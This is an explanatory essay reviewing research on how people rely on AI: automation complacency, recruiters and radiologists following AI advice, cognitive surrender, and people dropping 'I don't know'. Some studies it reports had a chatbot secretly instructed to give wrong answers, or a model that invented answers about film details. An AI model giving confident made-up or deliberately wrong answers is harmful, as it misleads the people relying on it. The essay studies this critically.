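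Muting worked fairly well. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their AIs always on, and teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, usually only slightly, but often after the AI had already lost the team points. The remaining 18% muted a useful AI too early, by almost ten questions on average in a 20-question game.

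In the other part, teams agreed on an answer, saw the suggestions of two AIs and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right about 43% of the time and their final ones about 82%. A randomly chosen AI would have been right 59% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and that an AI misled them in 1.5% of the cases where it could have.

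These error rates are not directly comparable with the muting results, which the researchers measured against perfect foresight. Still, judging an answer should be easier than deciding whether to delegate before seeing it, because a team that sees an answer can check it against the clues and may recognise it as right even if nobody on the team could have produced it. A team deciding whether to mute an AI has to predict the AI's next answer from its previous ones. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 60.7% of the time.

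Players noticed that the AIs' abilities were uneven. They muted the AIs more on topics where they were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. A muted AI still made suggestions in the other part of the game, so a team that distrusted its timing could use its knowledge. When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one in 27% of cases at first and 75% later.

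This result is among the more encouraging on people's ability to learn what an AI can do, but the players were experts who quickly found out which answers were right. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80% on questions written to exploit the weaknesses of AI or humans. Jordan Boyd-Graber, one of the researchers, says in Terp's *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that computers are now more accurate than even good human players. With a stronger AI, players might err mainly by muting it at all.

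### Why uneven ability misleads people

A person's ability at one task is a reasonably good guide to their ability at another, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly do arithmetic. AI systems can break this pattern by failing at something easy after succeeding at something hard. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were good at guessing a human's performance on one task from another but poor at doing the same for a language model. It also describes work that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for GPT-4's mix of strong and weak results on tasks that looked similar. In that work, access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

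Earlier studies suggest two reasons for these mistakes. One is that people expect AI to be more uniform than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how many out of 12 another person or an AI had got right. They expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a person's. Without feedback, they also thought the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions on average, and the other person by 0.8. Feedback quickly improved their estimates, but even after 16 rounds they rated accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than similarly accurate people.

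People also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people take an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy, or its success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. So someone who needs help with tax law may reject an AI because it miscounted the letters in a word, even though it might have handled the tax law well. If an AI solves an olympiad problem, people may trust it with a simpler task that it does badly. Public demonstrations of AI beating human champions are the kind of success that people over-interpret.

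A more capable AI can give worse results in use if its abilities are uneven. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who tries the second concludes that it is good at maths and gives it every problem, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

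Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The first model gets 100 questions and answers them all correctly. The second gets 300 and answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses half a point, the second model is more useful, with 150 points against 100. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the second model scores 0. Its ability has not changed, but people now trust it with questions it can't answer, and the harm depends on how serious those mistakes are.

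Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,972 cases in which people estimated a language model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and estimated the chance again. The questions came from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimates for the other, so people do not generalise indiscriminately. The researchers then used these data to predict which questions people would give to various models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The choices were simulated, and the models are now old.

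Progress since then may have made the problem less frequent but also harder to detect. If an AI fails at one kind of task in 20, a user who tries it on ten kinds chosen at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). That user would be right to think highly of the AI but wouldn't know which kind of task to keep doing themselves.

Longer experience does not necessarily correct such errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people overestimate and underestimate AI's capability, and that repeated use cannot fully remove these errors because AI's true capability is hard to learn. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take them 43 seconds with AI and 99 seconds without it. The tasks actually took 86 and 94 seconds, so AI saved about 8 seconds, not the predicted 56. People who had used AI on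 earlier tasks used it more on later ones and believed more strongly that it made them faster.

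## Better AI and less careful human checking

People can cede control to an AI without deciding to. A recruiter who has the final say over an AI's recommendations but stops reading the applications has in effect left the choice to the AI. Aviation and medical studies show fairly clearly that people with a usually reliable aid miss problems they would have caught without it. An experiment with recruiters popularized the stronger claim that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, but its results are weaker than its reputation suggests.

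### The cost of a check

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and it improves the result only if the answer is wrong. A more reliable AI is wrong less often, so people have less reason to check it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either act on it or spend effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. The recruiter investigates only if the chance of deciding wrongly without investigating is greater than the effort required, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. When the AI is more precise, fewer candidates are uncertain enough to investigate.

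Suppose a reviewer handles 100 recommendations. Checking one takes $2 worth of effort and always reveals the right answer, and each mistake that gets through costs the reviewer $10. If the AI is wrong 30 times in 100, the average check saves 0.3 × $10 = $3, so the reviewer checks everything and no mistakes get through. If a better AI is wrong 10 times in 100, the average check saves only $1, so the reviewer checks nothing and 10 mistakes get through.

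The reviewer in this example made a reasonable choice, because the mistakes cost the reviewer $100 and checking would have cost $200. But if each mistake costs the employer $50, each check of the better AI's work saves the employer $5 on average, so the employer would want the reviewer to keep checking. With these numbers, their interests conflict whenever the AI's error rate is between 4% and 20%.

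In Dell'Acqua's model, the joint accuracy of human and AI follows a U-shaped curve as the AI improves. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because people investigate everything, and perfect again when the AI never errs, but mistakes get through in between. People who underrate the AI make more accurate decisions because they investigate more. Both results depend on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort made people more accurate but not perfect, the curve would be J-shaped, so some improvements in the AI would still lower joint accuracy. If the AI were more accurate than the person investigating, distrust could make decisions worse.

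### The recruiter experiment

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, at an average of $40.25 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. Recruiters had to click a button to reveal each part of an application, which let him record how much they looked at.

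He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with an AI were told in the instructions how accurate it was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI's help, learning after each one whether their decision was correct. The main analysis covers the next 32 applications, which came without feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

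| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between any groups. So the experiment shows that the worse AI made people work longer, but it doesn't show that the better one made them work less than they would have alone.

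The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the ten-point score, which also takes account of confidence and runs from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a correct one made with extreme confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters, but his estimates for experienced and less experienced recruiters are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ.

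Popular accounts overstate these results. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, but Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse ones. They also overruled the AI in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%. In a similar account on Big Think, they "blindly followed" it.

Overruling the AI did more harm than good. If following the AI means making the same choice it did, the figures imply that in every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of the 85% AI's 15 mistakes but overruled about 18 of its correct recommendations. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the firm would have got 85% accuracy by removing the recruiters. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

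The same calculation for the 75% AI suggests that recruiters corrected about 95% of its mistakes. Recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so that figure is hard to believe, and the 53% in the table may understate how often they followed the AI. Dell'Acqua does not report accuracy separately for applications that the AI got wrong, which would have shown much more directly whether a better AI makes people miss its mistakes.

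Dell'Acqua also compares the two imperfect AIs and estimates that following the AI more often lowered recruiters' scores. But the estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that the AI's quality affected recruiters' accuracy only by changing how often they followed it. That can't be quite right, because the 85% AI also gave better advice.

Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have affected how hard they worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time, which seems right because the evidence for it is much stronger.

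### Complacency in the cockpit

Aviation researchers had worried about the same problem for decades and called it complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They had to notice any it missed. For some participants the system's reliability was constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

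*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 people. In each ten-minute block, the system caught either 14 or 9 of 16 malfunctions. People whose system alternated between these levels were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose system stayed at one level kept missing many of them. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a constant system improved but did not catch up with the others.

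People with a constant system did about equally well whether it caught 14 malfunctions or 9. If they had only been weighing the effort of a check against what it might find, they should have watched the better system less. The study was too small to rule out such a difference, but the result suggests that a system's consistency also affects how closely people watch it. The researchers suggest that people who see a system behave the same way every time judge it early and then stop questioning it.

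In another finding from 1993, participants noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This fits the effort account better, because checking takes little effort when there is nothing else to do.

Neither experiment shows whether people would have noticed more without an aid, but one that Skitka published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 does. Among its 80 students, those without an aid missed hardly any of the events that those with one overlooked. Researchers call such misses errors of omission, and following an aid's wrong instructions an error of commission.

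In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka explains that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also thought that people slack off when they share a task with a computer, as they do in groups, and that they defer to it as an authority. In the experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

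Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

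### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors can make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

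*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably helped radiologists do better than they would have alone. The ten correct suggestions also demonstrated the AI's capability, but since every radiologist saw them, the experiment can't show how much they added to the AI's influence.

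Radiologists who accept a wrong AI suggestion may have looked less carefully, or they may have looked carefully and deferred to the AI. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests that at least some look less carefully. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time, which is the most direct evidence of reduced checking in any of these studies.

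Language models could make the problem worse, because their fluent and confident answers may seem more certain than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a related randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which some doctors received erroneous recommendations from a language model and others received error-free ones. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model.

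This design measures the harm from errors in the advice, but it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* did measure performance without AI, in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice greatly improved their decisions.

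Studies of doctors at work are more reassuring. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. The reviewing doctors judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of these the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. But clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, so they were far from adopting everything the model suggested. In 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk that was in their first version of the notes.

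A randomised trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya followed in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients. If clinicians checked less carefully, any harm was too small to detect or the model's good advice made up for it.

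*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which looked for signs that doctors had copied a language model's assessments into their own notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the model's help from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But neither this trial nor the Kenyan one planted errors, so they don't show whether doctors would have noticed a bad recommendation.

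Ignoring a good model can also lead to worse decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Like the recruiters, these doctors seem to have made too little use of the AI's ability.

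### When checking less is reasonable

Skipping a check is reasonable if the effort would do more good elsewhere or if the check is less reliable than the AI. Recruiters who were right 72% of the time had little reason to second-guess an AI that was right 85% of the time, unless they could tell which of its recommendations were doubtful. The students in Skitka's experiment had much less excuse for following wrong instructions, because the gauges on the same screen were always right.

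Skipping a check can also be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for others. A radiologist who only glances at a scan that the AI has cleared saves some time, but the patient suffers most of the harm if a cancer is missed. Experiments that pay people for their own accuracy provide little evidence about this conflict, because the participants themselves earn less when they make mistakes.

Checking an AI's work less carefully may be a sensible way to save effort or a lapse. To tell which, researchers need to know what people would have noticed without the AI and what they gained by checking less. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows neither. Dell'Acqua's experiment shows how accurate recruiters were without AI, but the recruiters had no other task to spend the saved time on.

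The aviation studies are more useful here because participants had several tasks at once. If they had moved their attention to where it was needed more, they should have done better on the other tasks. But Skitka reports that students with the aid did not track significantly better than students without it, and that they found the session just as difficult. In the 1992 experiment, people with a constant system monitored it less well than people with a varying one, but they did not track significantly better either. The missed events therefore look more like lapses than a good use of limited attention, although people may have gained in ways the researchers did not measure.

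A follow-up experiment by Skitka also suggests that teaching people about these errors prevents only some of them. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students in the last group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could verify. Telling students that they must verify did not significantly help, nor did having a partner or adding the word "Verify" to each instruction.

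None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. People given a wrong instruction at least know what to check, but when an aid gives no alert, they have to keep watching everything.

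## Accepting AI answers that are wrong

People often accept an AI's answer without any evidence that it is good at the task. The radiologists and pilots who followed bad advice had aids that seemed reliable, but in three sets of experiments from 2026, participants deferred to AI that was wrong half the time, wrong almost every time, or not making real predictions. None of the experiments first showed people that the AI outperformed humans, so they measure how much people defer to AI because of its reputation and how it presents its answers.

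### Trick questions with planted mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven Cognitive Reflection Test questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants with access to AI could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

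The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no AI. The other 238 consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

The second figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because people often reach the tempting wrong answer by themselves. Participants without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Participants with AI got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. They asked for that answer on only 53% of these questions. Assuming that the chatbot made no difference when they ignored it, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did ask (14.3 / 0.528). So of every 80 times that people gave the AI's wrong answer, the AI caused the error about 27 times,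 and they would have been wrong anyway the other 53.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to support one's own reasoning. Across the three experiments, they classify 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong AI as surrender. But they inferred this from people's answers and did not observe how people reached them. Someone who wrongly worked out that the ball costs 10 cents, and then found that the AI agreed, would also count as surrendering.

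The AI didn't make people less accurate overall. When half of its answers were wrong, participants with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, slightly more than those without it. But the people with AI became more overconfident. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without AI. Confidence was not significantly lower among people whose AI was set to be wrong more often.

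People who trusted AI more consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them, and people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the AI less. In the second experiment, with 485 people, trust again predicted who would follow the AI, but the other two traits did not. But participants rated their trust after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

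Some participants in the second experiment had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made them less accurate with or without AI, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

The third experiment, with 450 people, comes closest to testing performance feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more selective, not more averse to AI.

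| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback also made people much better at answering without AI. Access to a wrong AI answer therefore still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the other group. This difference could be chance, since each person in the third experiment answered only one question without AI. But there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers, even though people rejected more of them.

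### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would sooner decline to answer than guess, which Shaw and Nave did not. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation or the vehicle a character drives. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know", both of which the researchers call suspending judgment.

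The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI chose whether to see its answer to each question. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no deduction for "I don't know".

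| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

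Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have gotten right on their own. Among unpaid participants in the last three experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so this happened on at least 18 questions in 100.

Confidence, by contrast, rose with AI. In the third experiment, the only one to measure it, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. For paid participants, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. Asking people how confident they were may have encouraged them to guess, which would explain why "I don't know" was less common in this experiment even without AI.

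Payment helped a little. Paid people asked for the AI's answer less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the third experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. In the last two experiments, payment made people more accurate only if they had AI, apparently because they overrode it more often. Payment narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without AI from 17 points to 11 in the fourth experiment, and from 20 to 13 in the fifth.

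But payment made people only slightly more willing to say "I don't know", and the increase was about the same with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted an increase mainly among people without AI. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. The averages from the fourth experiment imply that paid participants lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. These stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

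Participants did not know that the AI was usually wrong, and they apparently got no feedback that would have told them. Its error rate therefore doesn't show that they delegated unwisely, though the researchers argue that it does. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films 70% of the time should follow its answer instead of saying "I don't know", even with money at stake. That expectation is not absurd, because when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed the question about the character's vehicle but were often right on the others.

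In the experiments, people did not distinguish invented answers from well-founded ones, and having an answer made them feel they knew. The experiments don't show that this is specific to AI, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website.

AI can also make people overconfident when it helps them. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, those who used AI did better but overestimated their scores, and paying them did not correct this. They were about as confident on questions they got wrong as on those they got right.

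### An AI that predicts one's own choice

People can also change their behaviour because they think an AI has predicted it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem in four experiments with 1,305 participants.

In the basic game, participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. They did not know the prediction, and their choice could not change what was in the boxes.

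One argument for taking both boxes is that Box B is already either full or empty, so taking Box A as well adds $1 either way. But someone who thinks the AI can predict their choice may treat that choice as evidence of what it predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually get $3 and people who take both will usually get only $1, so giving up the sure dollar looks better.

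How accurate the AI must be for this second argument to work is easy to calculate. If p is the chance that it predicts correctly, the expected winnings are:

only Box B = 3p

both boxes = 1 + 3(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 2/3, so taking only Box B is better if the AI is right more often than that. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason, since the choice cannot affect the boxes. Naito and Shirado therefore don't assume that giving up the dollar is irrational.

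In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the dollar and took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had determined what was in the box. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were about 43% with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Combining the two experiments gives an odds ratio of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). An odds ratio of that size would raise a share of 20% to about 46%, which is 2.3 times as many people, not 3.39 times. The shares above give quite different odds ratios for the two experiments, about 2.0 and 4.3, so the combined figure is less precise than it looks.

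The AI was fictitious, no system predicted anyone's choice, and participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. Yet those in the second experiment thought on average that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for the random generator.

This belief doesn't fully explain why people took only Box B. If the AI were right 62% of the time, people would get $1.86 on average for taking only Box B and $2.14 for taking both. Taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than 67% of the time. People who took one box and people who took both also had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as tied to the prediction.

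Some participants' explanations fit that account. One wrote that the only way to get the most money was to "suppress my desire for security" and commit to Box B. Others were trying to outwit the AI. One expected the AI to classify them as cautious, so they did the opposite and took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B would be empty and they would get nothing. So at least some of the effect seems to come from muddled attempts to beat the AI, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check. People who scored higher on a measure of AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar, so the effect did not come from ignorance about AI in general.

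The effect also appears when the prediction comes from a human expert. A third experiment gave 303 people imaginary situations with the same structure. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. They then had to choose whether to accept another interview. Across the situations, people gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had.

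### When the predictions fail

In the fourth experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted that half of them would take only Box B and that the other half would take both boxes. In the first group, the share who took only Box B stayed about the same. In the second group, where taking only Box B earned nothing each time, the share fell significantly but was still 30.6% in the last round, twice the 15.3% in the earlier experiment with the random generator.

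Naito and Shirado conclude that AI predictions can influence people even after repeated failures. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The AI failed only when people took Box B alone, so the 30.6% may include people who switched between choices and saw it succeed when they took both boxes. The comparison figure also comes from a different experiment, in which people played only once.

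On average, participants thought the AI was right 57.6% of the time, and this did not change significantly over the five rounds. Their estimate was fairly close to the AI's actual accuracy, which rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The improvement came entirely from people changing their behaviour, mostly because they stopped choosing only Box B after repeatedly finding it empty. Someone who saw only the results might have thought the AI was learning to predict people, so a record of success is poor evidence of capability if people adapt to the predictions.

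### Losing confidence when AI disagrees

AI advice can make people less confident in their own judgments. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in August 2026. After a short conversation with another player, each of the 440 participants predicted how much money that player had given them and said how confident they were. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially if they rejected the advice.

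The contrast with the other experiments is most likely due to the order of events. People in the film experiments could see the AI's answer before committing to one, and most had little idea of their own, so the AI gave them a definite answer when they were unsure. People in the money experiment had already made a prediction when the AI contradicted it. Agreeing with an AI may make people more confident and disagreeing with it less so, which would give them a reason to follow it whether or not it is right.

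That explanation is speculative because the experiments also differed in other ways. The money experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have happened anyway when people reconsidered. Its participants were also selective about following the AI. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) similarly describes reliance as a balance between people's confidence in the system and in themselves. On obscure film questions, people have much more confidence in the AI than in themselves.

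### Reputation, presentation and visible errors

The box game gives the clearest evidence that AI's existing reputation matters. Some participants first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their purchases and attitude to risk, summed up their personality and claimed to know what they would do next. They were no more likely to take only Box B (42%) than people who had merely read that an "AI system" had made a prediction (45%), so the chatbot's apparent insight added nothing to what people already assumed about AI.

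The way an AI presents an answer can affect whether people accept it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones, when it expressed high confidence, and tended to reject even accurate ones when it expressed low confidence. The chatbot in the trick-question experiments gave a reason for every answer, right or wrong, which may also have made people more likely to accept its answers. No one received an answer without a reason, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed.

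These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that people avoid a forecasting model after seeing its errors, because people in the film experiments apparently never learned that the AI was wrong. In that respect they resemble the 2015 participants who had not seen the model perform, most of whom also relied on it. In the third trick-question experiment, where people did learn whether their answers were right, they rejected wrong advice about twice as often. Payment may have caused some of that change, because the same people received both feedback and payment.

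Participants in that experiment could also reject one answer and accept the next, while those in 2015 had to use the model for all of their paid forecasts or none. Seeing errors may therefore make people more selective when they can judge each answer, and unwilling to use an AI at all when they can't.

None of these experiments shows whether people would have deferred more if they had first seen the AI outperform humans. Some left little room for an increase. People with AI said "I don't know" to only 1% to 8% of the film questions. In the first trick-question experiment, people already followed about four in five of the wrong answers they requested. But they requested an answer to only about half of the questions, and those who trusted AI more asked more often. Seeing an AI outperform humans might therefore make people consult it more often, with less effect on whether they believe its answers.

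## Support for AI decisions in government

Support for letting AI make government decisions, such as who gets parole or a visa, is limited. It rises when people read that AI is accurate or efficient, and when they distrust the officials who would otherwise decide. Being subject to an algorithm's decision seems to change people's views very little.

### Working for an algorithm

Some technology experts argue that people will accept AI in government once they get used to it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in a field experiment that began in February 2023, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and surveyed them three times. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 completed the final survey.

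In the first survey, workers said how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for government decisions, such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and who should get food stamps. The researchers then told them about two more tasks: cataloguing short texts for $1, or rating the tone of comments for $3. They described the $3 task as suitable for people who were good at "seeing the bigger picture", so it appealed to workers' pride as well as paying more.

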